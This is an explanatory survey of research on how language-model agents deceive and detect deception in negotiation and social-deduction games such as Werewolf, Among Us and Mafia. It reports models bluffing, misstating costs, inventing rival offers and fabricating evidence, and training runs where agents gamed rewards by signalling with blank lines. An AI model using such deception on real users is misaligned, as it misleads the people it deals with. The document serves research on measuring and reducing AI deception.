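In bargaining, a negotiator can mislead the other side about what it wants. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) found that small neural networks could learn to do this without being taught to. Two agents bargained over books, hats and balls in the game described earlier. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate human negotiators, then rewarded it for the points it won in practice negotiations. They also had it simulate how the conversation might continue after several possible messages and choose the message expected to earn the most points. Some of the trained agents asked for an item that was worth nothing to them and later "conceded" it.

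An example with invented values shows why this can work. The pool holds two hats, two balls and one book.

| Item | Value to Ann's agent | Value to Ben's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each hat | 0 | 3 |
| Each ball | 4 | 1 |
| The book | 2 | 2 |

Both agents value the whole pool at 10 points. If Ann's agent admits that hats are worth nothing to it, Ben's agent gets them without giving anything up and can reasonably ask for the book as well. Ann's agent then gets the balls, Ben's gets the hats and the book, and each agent scores 8 points.

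Now suppose that Ann's agent opens by asking for both hats and one ball. After some resistance, it gives up the hats in return for the other ball and the book. It scores 10 points and Ben's agent scores 6, but Ben's agent may think it did well because Ann's agent seemed to give up a lot. The opening request is a bluff, and if Ann's agent also says it needs the hats, it is lying.

As with CFR in poker, the training did not reward deception itself. The agents earned points only for the final split, and feigning interest in an item sometimes improved it. Lewis and colleagues describe instances of this tactic, which shows that it can emerge but not how common it is.

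### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Counting false statements would miss much of this, because asking for hats is not a statement of fact. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure the change in the listener's beliefs. They list the relevant facts and give each one the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A language model estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener believes each of them. The measure, which they call belief misalignment, is

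(*d*_end − *d*_start) / *n*,

where *d* is the sum over all facts of the absolute difference between truth and belief, and *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent.

Suppose a seller is showing a house on a noisy street, with a large garden but no garage. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of three claims, that there is a garage, that the garden is large and that the street is quiet, so *d* starts at 1.5. The seller then sends two messages that raise the buyer's belief in the garage to 0.9. Now *d* is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the misalignment is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

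But if the seller also truthfully praises the garden and raises that belief to 0.9, *d* falls back to 1.5 and the misalignment to zero, so a true statement can cancel out a lie in the total. Silence about the noisy street does not change the misalignment, because it leaves the buyer's belief unchanged. The measure therefore omits withholding that only leaves a false belief in place, although the broad definition of deception includes it. It also ignores intention, so an honest mistake counts as much as a lie.

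Belief misalignment came closest to human judgement. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.67 for a count of the messages that a judge model labelled deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, on house showings, nutrition advice, charity appeals and the item bargaining from *Deal or No Deal?*. By the simple count, an average of 26% of messages were deceptive across the four tasks, and 39.5% were deceptive in item bargaining. Belief misalignment in item bargaining, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was highest for GPT-4o-mini at 0.48 and lowest for a Mistral model at 0.11. These scores can be used to compare models, but they do not measure the share of messages that were deceptive.

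The prompts in these conversations did not tell the models to deceive. When a prompt did, the models' deception scores in item bargaining rose sharply. Telling them to get the best result for themselves lowered the scores. This is surprising if deception is the natural way to win, but Abdulhai and colleagues also note that most of the models were bad at this task and tended to give literal answers, and a weak negotiator may mislead people without profiting from it.

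The researchers then trained a small Llama model to be less deceptive in house showings by penalizing belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. They report no significant loss in performance, but the trained model's task reward was 0.40, about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned version's 0.53. Training on a filtered set of conversations reduced deception less, with a misalignment score of 0.25, but kept the task reward at 0.52.

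### Misstated prices and whether they paid

Newer models also mislead each other about prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

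Sometimes only one side knew the other's limit. Economic theory predicts that this side will get most of the surplus, the difference between the two limits. In one negotiation over rice, an informed seller whose limit was $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models tested, rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, with 0 for outright lies, 1 for claims that were misleading but technically true, and 2 for withholding information without lying.

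| Model | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's share of surplus | Honesty (seller / buyer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 / 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 / 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 / 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 / 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 / 1.23 |

The informed side misled the other in every case and still got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side made an extreme first offer and the informed side gave way to it. An informed seller could see that even a low bid was profitable, while a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit had less reason to offer more. The misleading claims evidently did not make up for this disadvantage. But since every model was about equally dishonest, we can't tell from the results how an honest informed seller would have done, and it might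 have got even less.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its share of the surplus lowered its honesty score by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. Prices moved strongly in its favour, and one trained seller charged so much that the buyer lost money on average. When a single model learned both roles by playing itself, its price demands became much tougher but its messages stayed as bland as before, so the gains did not necessarily come from better lies. It also closed fewer deals, and the two sides together earned less than before training.

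In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated with each other in exercises from business school courses, and judge models identified the lies. The lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For example, o4-mini's lie rate was 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a price negotiation leaves little to argue with except claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the other side cannot check.

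Models that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share of the joint gain. A side that always lied could expect 3.2 percentage points more than if both sides lied equally often. By this estimate, the average difference in lying between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would be worth less than one percentage point. The link may not be causal, because a model that bargains hard may both lie more and concede less. Models with a worse reputation score also got more, which fits this explanation. Each negotiation stood alone, so a liar never had to face the same opponent again.

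An agent that makes a false claim can also lose the deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between GPT-5.1 as buyer and Claude Sonnet 5 as seller that included a false claim about costs. The buyer finally offered 26, which by the paper's calculation would have given the seller a profit of 3.6 and the buyer only 0.6. The seller refused, and both got nothing. Models can also make false claims about rival offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented alternatives to the deal under discussion, o4-mini most of all.

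Skill and deception are harder to separate when models negotiate with people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain in 68 negotiations over the price of a property. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than half. The analysis linking lies to profits covers only negotiations between models, so it does not show whether lying helped GPT-5 against the students. Not all models bargain this hard. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that, in a different bargaining game, language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness.

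An agent's behavior also depends heavily on its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. The competition tested how well existing negotiation theory applies to such agents and was not designed to measure lying. Any deception by the agents would be weak evidence of a model's own propensity to deceive, because the participants chose the tactics.

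## How language-model agents hide and infer roles in Werewolf-style games

Unlike Diplomacy and bargaining, Werewolf-style games give some players a role they must hide. Agents have to infer other players' roles from what those players say and do, and a werewolf also has to say things that mislead the others about who has which role.

### One turn of the game

The simplest agents consist of a language model and a program that runs the game. *Game Arena* (2026) describes such a set-up for eight-player Werewolf. At each step, the model receives a log of events, a description of the current task and an instruction to put its team's victory above its own survival. It reasons in writing and then acts. If the program still can't read its answer after several attempts, the model forfeits the turn.

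More elaborate agents divide the turn into stages. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes one for a game with two werewolves, a seer, three ordinary villagers and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. The model starts with its role, its night actions, all the players' public statements and votes, and, if it is a werewolf, its teammate's identity.

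The model then guesses every other player's role, citing evidence and giving a confidence *c* from 5 (a guess) to 10 (certain). The program converts this into a reliability score of 11 − *c* for a suspected werewolf and *c* for a player judged loyal. It labels statements from players who score above 6 as potential truths and all others as potential deceptions, and the model reads these labeled statements when it next guesses roles, so a liar who gains the model's trust early can keep it for some time. The program also deletes statements that the model never cites as evidence, so a harmless remark from the first day may be gone by the time a later remark contradicts it.

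Next, the agent decides what to claim and how to say it. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the model first writes its intended claims in a fixed format, then turns them into ordinary speech. The other players see only the speech. The agent in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) also decides whether to speak, whereas most earlier agents chose only what to say when their turn came. After the discussion, the players vote, and the agent uses the result to revise its estimates.

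### Working out who the werewolves are

Consider an ordinary villager in the seven-player game before anyone has died. Two of the other six players are werewolves, so each is a werewolf with probability 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose player 4 now does something that is three times as likely from a werewolf as from a loyal player, such as pressing for a vote before the seer has spoken. Bayes' rule gives

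new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | werewolf) / P(behaviour | loyal player).

The odds become 3 to 2, so the villager should now think player 4 is a werewolf with probability 60%.

The villager's estimates for the other players change too, because there are exactly two werewolves. The six players form 15 possible pairs. The five pairs that include player 4 now count three times as much as the other ten, for a total weight of 25. Any other player belongs to one pair with player 4 and four pairs without, for a combined weight of 7 out of 25, so the probability that they are a werewolf falls from 33% to 28%. A werewolf who casts suspicion on a villager therefore also looks more innocent.

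Contradictory claims can be even more informative. Suppose two players claim to be the seer, and the villager is sure that one is telling the truth and that only a werewolf would lie. Each claimant then has a 50% chance of being a werewolf, and each of the other four players has a 25% chance of being the second werewolf, so the villager should vote for one of the claimants. In this situation, a plain language-model agent that Xu and colleagues tested declined to vote 69% of the time.

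### Keeping several listeners unsuspicious

A werewolf wants to say things that loyal players are more likely to say than werewolves are. But its listeners know different things, so the same statement can reassure some of them and expose the werewolf to others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a werewolf is speaking to five loyal players and wants to keep their average suspicion low. Each listener starts out thinking there is a 1/3 chance that the speaker is a werewolf. A bland remark is 1.5 times as likely from a werewolf as from a loyal player, so it raises every estimate to 43%. A claim to be the doctor is half as likely from a werewolf as from a loyal player, so it lowers four listeners' estimates to 20%. The fifth listener is the real doctor, who knows the claim is false and moves to 100%. The average is then 36%, lower than after the bland remark. But if the real doctor objects,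 the other four listeners face two rival claims and move to 50%, which raises the average to 60%. By this measure, the false claim is better than the bland remark only if the chance of an objection is below about 29%.

One of Xu and colleagues' agents, playing a werewolf, was the last to speak before a vote, and nobody had claimed to be the seer. It wrote in its private reasoning that it should make the claim itself, then announced that it had checked player 4 and found a werewolf. Player 4 was innocent but could not reply before the vote.

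A werewolf's votes also have to fit what it says. In another game, the seer had accused the agent's fellow werewolf, and most players believed the seer. The agent voted against its teammate, reasoning that this would help it keep the others' trust.

### Choosing among varied statements

*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) describes an early approach that relies on prompting and leaves the language model unchanged. The prompt contains the rules, the latest messages, the most informative older messages, a reflection on the model's situation and advice drawn from earlier games. The model then reasons about what to say before speaking. Xu and colleagues adapted this method to their rules and tested it against their own agent. The adapted method won 22% of games as the villagers and 60% as the werewolves, compared with 16% and 54% for a model that simply reasoned and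 acted.

A model can reason well and still play predictably. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. It correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, yet favoured rock. In Werewolf, their plain agent tended to kill player 0 on the first night, so a doctor who noticed this could protect player 0 that night in every game.

Their solution was to have the language model propose three actions and a small separate network choose one. For speeches, the model wrote one proposal at a time, each strategically different from the last. The program converted the situation and each proposal into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the network used these to give each proposal a probability of being chosen. The researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to rewards. A win earned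 100 points, a loss took away 100, and smaller rewards included one point for a villager who voted for a werewolf. During training, the network played alongside earlier versions of itself and six fixed agents with set styles, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser.

The finished agent had the highest win rate in both roles against each of the four other methods tested. The trained network was essential to this, because the language model did no better when it chose among its three proposals itself than when it made only one. The closest competitor chose from 13 fixed actions, such as "claim to be a Seer", and then put them into words, much as Cicero wrote messages about planned moves. None of the 13 actions covered situations such as a werewolf deciding whether to defend an accused teammate.

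Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people. In one test, six people played with a seventh player, either a person or one of two agents. The people knew which players were AI agents. The table shows how often the seventh player won.

| Seventh player | As a villager | As a werewolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain language-model agent | 29% | 54% |
| Agent with trained network | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 38% | 66% |

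The agent with the trained network did about as well as an average participant. But each figure comes from 100 games, so chance could just about explain even its 13-point lead over the plain agent when playing as a werewolf.

When playing a werewolf, the agent wrote its private reasoning and its public speech in the same answer, and the speech occasionally revealed its role. It also contradicted its earlier lies. In one case, a werewolf claimed to be the doctor on the first day, then said on the second that it had no information about the night. Xu and colleagues report that choosing among several proposals made both errors less common. They suggest generating the reasoning and the speech separately to prevent more of the leaks.

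The network could only choose from what the language model proposed, so the same group's next method, LSPO, trains the language model too. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) collect speeches from practice games and group them by the similarity of their embeddings. Each group counts as a single action, such as "pretend to be the seer". This makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimisation, the method that poker programs use to work out how often to bluff. The researchers then train the language model to prefer speeches from the groups that this method favours, and repeat the process with the model's new speeches.

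In the first round, werewolves accidentally revealed their role in one group of speeches. This group later disappeared, and new ones appeared in which werewolves invented seer reports or defended a teammate by accusing somebody else. Over three rounds, the werewolves' win rate against the final version rose from 54% to 73%, and the villagers' rose from 18% to 27%.

LSPO's advantage over other methods is less certain. It won 50% of games overall, compared with 47% for the 2023 method and 38% for plain prompting, but the uncertainty on each figure is about ten points, and no people played in these games. The method also lacks the guarantee it has in heads-up poker, because Werewolf has more than two players and the villagers don't know who their allies are. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a gap of only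 3.6 points between plain prompting (35.0%) and LSPO (38.6%), possibly because a stronger model can already do much of what LSPO was designed to add.

### Rewarding a message for its effect on listeners

An agent learns very little from a win or loss about which of its messages helped. A villager can identify both werewolves and still lose because nobody else listened. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on six games and rewarded them only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but had fallen to 0.38 by the end.

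Rewarding correct guesses about roles worked better. Before this training, a small Qwen model got worse at identifying the werewolves as a game went on, even though it had more evidence. Its F-score fell from about 0.42 after the first day to 0.34 after the third. After training, the score instead rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The improvement appeared in several model families, although the researchers mark one of their other runs as unfinished.

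In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues reward agents for their messages as well as their guesses. The agents play a simplified *Among Us* with four crewmates and one impostor. Players move between rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. In each discussion, every player speaks twice before the vote. Before the discussion and after every message, the researchers also ask each crewmate whom it would vote for and record the probability its model assigns to the true impostor.

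The training uses these probabilities in two ways. To teach listening, it penalises a crewmate by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the crewmate gives to the true impostor. To teach speaking, it rewards the speaker by

*B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message),

where *B* is the sum of *p* over all living crewmates. For example, if a message raises two crewmates from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the speaker earns 0.5. For an impostor the sign is reversed, so it earns more the further its messages lower the crewmates' total suspicion of it. This is the werewolf's problem from the earlier example turned into a training signal. The sum is only a rough guide to votes, however. Lowering five listeners' suspicion by 0.1 each earns as much as lowering one listener's by 0.5, even if only the second would change a vote.

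The crewmates won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards, and more than three times as often as an untrained model over four times their size. The listening penalty produced most of this improvement, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates against each other in turn, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Impostors learned to copy how crewmates talked and to accuse someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, which sometimes helped the impostor. All the reported opponents were models.

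In some training runs, the models learned to win without a real discussion. In one, the crewmates learned to output blank lines, and everyone voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's model fixed, so that the crewmates could not coordinate on such a signal. They also had to penalise departures from ordinary language, because the models otherwise drifted into random text.

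The crewmates also lied, sometimes inventing evidence to get the others to vote out the real impostor. Crewmates, unlike impostors, have no need to lie. But these lies are better evidence about the reward than about the model's original tendencies, because the reward was based on whether listeners moved towards the right answer, regardless of whether the evidence was true.

Zhang and colleagues built their 2025 system, the Stackelberg Speaker, to influence one listener at a time, the player who speaks next. A large model writes a draft message, along with three replies that it would like to hear from that player and three that it would not. A smaller model then rewrites the draft. During training, a third model estimates how likely each reply is after the rewritten message, and the reward is

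sum of log P(wanted replies) − sum of log P(unwanted replies).

During training, the third model is given the next player's real role, which the speaker does not know during play. In 500 Werewolf games between agents, adding the rewriter to LSPO raised its win rate as a werewolf from 72.8% to 84.2%, and as a villager from 24.9% to 29.1%. The larger gain for werewolves suggests that the rewriter helps more with misleading others than with convincing them of the truth. But in another game, One Night Ultimate Werewolf, adding it to plain prompting helped only the villagers. The reward also depends only on the next player to speak, so a message could be rewarded for winning over that player even if it made the real doctor certain that the speaker was lying.

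Agents playing werewolves can learn to hide their role without being rewarded for changing other players' beliefs. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single small model played every role against itself, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end posed as plausible villager-side roles in about 59% of interactions, versus 35% for those eliminated earlier. Posing may have protected them, but survivors also had more time to do it.

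### Leaving the inference to a probability model

Language models can also fail at the simple counting that role inference requires. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *Avalon*. Two of five players are evil. A quest with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each failed quest must have included an evil player, so Eve, who went on neither, must be good. The smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not reach this conclusion.

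The researchers' agent, GRAIL, leaves such reasoning to a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities through probabilities and fixed rules. In their six-player game, the graph contains each player's role, the teams, votes and quest results so far, and the rule that exactly two players are evil. A small neural network, trained on data from more than 100,000 past games, excluding chat, estimates how likely each player is to be evil given this history. For each player, GRAIL then compares the most likely assignment of roles in which that player is evil with the most likely one in which they are good.

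The language model reads the chat and GRAIL's current estimate for a player, then answers only whether the estimate should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this answer into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. If β is 0.1 and the model answers "higher", the starting probability is 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the game events alone also suggest 60%, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, leaving aside the rule about two evil players. The researchers keep β near zero early in the game so that a few suspicious remarks cannot outweigh everything else.

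GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. In games between agents, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% on average. DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, which is not clearly different given 20 games per pairing. GRAIL generated less than a tenth as much text as DeepSeek-R1. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, GRAIL still won 75% of its games when its graph didn't use the conversation. The conversation mattered more against people, whose roles were harder for GRAIL to identify.

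For the human test, Rahimirad and colleagues recruited 44 people, who did not know that any players were programs. In each game, two people played the evil side against a third person and three agents. The good side won 67% of games when its agents used GRAIL and 27% when they used OpenAI's o4-mini. There were only 15 games of each kind, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Participants rated GRAIL's suggestions more helpful than those of the human players on the good side.

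GRAIL is better at inferring roles than at talking. It often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively, and several copies on one team repeat each other, so people can easily recognise them as programs. GRAIL also plays only the good side. To play the evil side, it would need to estimate what each opponent believes about it and how a statement would change that belief, but its graph represents only its own beliefs about the others.

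### Lessons from past games

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to a game with six villagers, a doctor and two werewolves. The Jester wins only if the others vote the Jester out, and so wants to look guilty. Villagers in ordinary Werewolf can do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious, but in this version that may make the Jester win, in which case the villagers and the werewolves both lose.

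After each statement, every other player rates how suspicious it was, from 0 to 1. The program then updates that player's suspicion of the speaker:

new suspicion = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old suspicion.

If suspicion is 0.2 and the next statement is rated 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.69. One bland statement rated 0.1 then lowers it to 0.28. Old evidence fades quickly under this update, whereas Bayes' rule keeps earlier evidence at full weight unless new evidence points the other way. The score therefore poorly reflects contradictions between statements made far apart.

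The Jester learns from written notes, without any change to the model itself. After each game, a language model reviews what happened and adds short lessons on tactics to use or avoid, which the next Jester reads. With ten games per condition, the notes raised the Jester's win rate from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40% to 60% for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1 had already won 70% without notes and did not improve. With so few games, these differences could be due to chance. The same player name was also the Jester in every game. When Mittal shuffled the roles and ran about 30 games per condition with GPT-4.1, the notes raised its win rate from 62.5% to 93.3%.

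The Jester's success lowered the villagers' win rate. In games with shuffled roles and no notes, GPT-4.1's villagers won about 35% of games with a Jester and all 11 games without one. Mittal concludes that the models vote based on suspicious behaviour without considering who benefits from it. Part of the gap arises simply because the Jester gives the villagers another way to lose, however well they reason.

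The werewolves' votes are better evidence for Mittal's conclusion. Werewolves know that a suspicious-looking player who is not their teammate must be the Jester or an unlucky villager, yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, and so lost those games. They may have joined the majority to avoid attention, as Xu and colleagues' agent did when it voted against its teammate.

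Only models played, and some of the lessons they wrote were subtler than others. In one, Llama wrote that the Jester should watch how others reacted and adjust. GPT-4.1 wrote that accusing several players in quick succession would make the Jester look erratic. DeepSeek wrote that the Jester should wait until the main suspect was gone and then vote against someone else, so as to look like a werewolf rather than a villager.

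## How well language models deceive and detect deception in Werewolf-style games

Researchers usually judge Werewolf agents by how often their team wins. This is a poor measure of deception, because a team can win without deceiving anyone. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore try to measure how well language models mislead other players and notice when others mislead them.

### Why winning is a poor measure

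Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Survival* that a player who makes bad decisions can still win thanks to strong teammates, and that a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while doing little for its own side.

The rules also favour one side or the other. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with four to eight players. Each extra impostor sharply reduced the crew's chance of winning, while the number of meetings and the length of the speeches made almost no difference. A model can therefore win more often as an impostor because it has more fellow impostors, without being any better at lying.

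Opponents can also be so easy to fool that beating them takes little skill. Song and colleagues mention a game in which a werewolf claimed to have been the werewolves' victim during the night. The witch, a villager who can save the victim, believed the claim despite having saved a different player that night.

A tournament can even out some of these effects by having every model play every role against the same opponents. The Decoder reports that in Foaster.ai's Werewolf benchmark, each pair of models played ten games per role. But the results still depend on night kills and votes as well as on what the players say.

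### A game with one decisive vote

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces Mini-Mafia, a reduced version of the game whose outcome depends almost entirely on one lie. The players are a mafioso (the werewolf's role), a detective and two villagers. At the start of every game, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice, in messages of at most 200 characters, and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager's vote decides the game.

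Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations. Costa and Vicente describe the results with the formula

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v* · (*m* − *d*),

where *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins. The number *m* stands for how well the mafioso's model deceives, *d* for how well the detective's model gets its knowledge across, and *v* for how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference. If the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, or if *v* is zero, the villager might as well toss a coin.

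If the detective is somewhat more convincing, so that *m* − *d* is −0.6, the mafioso wins 35% of games when *v* is 1 and 14% when *v* is 3. If the mafioso is more convincing by the same amount, raising *v* from 1 to 3 increases the mafioso's chances from 65% to 86%. Strictly, *v* measures how much the better argument sways the villager, although Costa and Vicente call it the ability to detect deception. A high *v* helps the villagers here because detectives usually argue better than mafiosi, who won only 35% of all games.

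Costa and Vicente tested the formula by fitting it to four fifths of the combinations and predicting the rest. Its mean squared error was 0.0073, 76.6% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. Most of that improvement comes from accounting for the fact that mafiosi usually lose. The paper's figures imply that always predicting 35% would have given an error of about 0.010, so the formula, which uses three numbers per model, reduces that error by roughly a quarter.

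The models differed most clearly as villagers. Grok 3 Mini, a small model from xAI, voted for the mafioso in 85.7% of games, while Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 50.6%, which is no better than chance. As detectives, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round 99.8% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 69.9% of games. If the detective stays silent, the mafioso may win without having to defend itself.

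A villager can vote wrongly without believing the lie. In one published game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her. It may have changed its mind or misunderstood what it was voting on. A GPT-4o agent playing Mafia in *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) did misunderstand a vote, mistaking the night vote on whom to kill for the daytime vote on whom to eliminate.

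Speaking last also helped both mafiosi and detectives. Mafiosi won 41% of the games in which they spoke last, six percentage points above their average, and detectives gained seven points. The players' names had a small effect, with "Bob" winning 2.2 points more often than "Diana". Apart from one additional test, all these results come from a single version of the prompt, so another wording might change the ranking.

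### Asking the players about each statement

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measures deception statement by statement in a game with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After speaking, an agent privately records whether its statement was deceptive and, if so, labels it as omission (leaving out something relevant), distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player judges whether the statement was deceptive and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

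The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. The table shows how often speakers labelled their own statements deceptive, and the average share of listeners who called them deceptive.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average share of listeners who agreed or suspected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) | 60.1% |
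| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) | 60.5% |

Villagers have no role to hide, yet they labelled almost as many of their statements deceptive as werewolves did. This may not mean that the models deceive when they don't need to, because the study counts leaving out a relevant detail as deception, and asking the agents about deception after every sentence may have prompted them to find some. Agarwal and colleagues attribute many of the villagers' labels to hedging and cautious omissions.

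The published figures also conflict. The paper's summary gives the werewolves' deception rate as 31%, less than half the rate in the table, and refers to 7,320 statements, while the table covers 324. It does not name the model that played. The rates are therefore too uncertain to compare with those from other studies.

The evidence that the agents were bad at detecting deception is somewhat firmer. Agarwal and colleagues report that listeners' judgements matched the speakers' labels 52% of the time. By their counts, 72% of the judgements concerned statements the speaker had labelled deceptive, so a listener who called everything deceptive would have done much better. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, about the same as if they had made accusations at random.

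In Agarwal and colleagues' results, 57.5% of listeners on average called omissions deceptive, compared with 40.1% for fabrications and 51.4% for statements that the speaker had labelled honest. This is the reverse of their conclusion that omissions tend to go undetected while fabrications get caught.

Outside judges can do better with less information. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took statements from 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. After seeing two examples from each side, five other language models each read 480 single statements, half from ordinary werewolves and half from ordinary villagers, and guessed the speaker's side. They were right 60.8–70.2% of the time, so werewolves' statements contain clues that listeners can use without knowing the rest of the game.

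These clues are not simple signs of lying. Werewolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did. Three human raters scored werewolves about 0.4 points higher than villagers, on a scale from 0 to 3, for their tendency to defend themselves at excessive length. Cui and colleagues stress that they did not check whether any statement was true. Werewolves can state facts and villagers can be mistaken, so the study's judges detected roles, and deception only indirectly.

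### Vague answers and outright lies

In Milkowski and Weninger's *Among Us* games, the impostors rarely said anything plainly false. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Google's Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as a player saying it was near a room but didn't really see what happened. It classified 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the two coders agreed with each other.

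Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises plain falsehoods but largely leaves vague answers alone. That would explain the pattern, but a weaker model may also give vague answers because it has lost track of where everyone was. They also list no category for honest statements, so a crewmate who truthfully reports having seen little could count as equivocating.

Equivocation did not help the impostors much. It made up 93.4% of deceptive statements in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, and the mix of deception types did not differ significantly between the two. The number of deceptive statements of each type did not predict the winner either.

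Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, with a correlation of about 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. Their results for whole games can't separate these two explanations.

Other models lie outright in similar games. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game modelled on Secret Hitler, in which a few fascists know one another and hide among a majority of liberals. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, and Grok 3 lied in two out of ten. With only about ten trials per model, the true rate could be as low as 70% for the models that always lied, and anywhere from about 3% to 56% for Grok 3. Even so, these results make it doubtful that stronger models share Llama 3.2's preference for equivocation.

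### Choosing what a winning player chose

Song and colleagues avoid the problem of weak opponents by testing models on games between skilled people. They transcribed more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show with 48 players, and marked the moments when the best player on the winning side made a decisive move. For each moment, they give a model the information that was public at the time and have it choose among nine possible strategies, counting the player's actual choice as correct.

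In one of these moments, a werewolf is posing as the guard, a villager who protects others. Under the show's rules, a werewolf can end the day's discussion at once by revealing itself. The false guard argues that real werewolves would already have used this rule and won, and dares them to use it now. This sounds like a defence to the villagers, but the false guard is also telling the other werewolves to use the rule. A model has to recognise both meanings to answer the question correctly.

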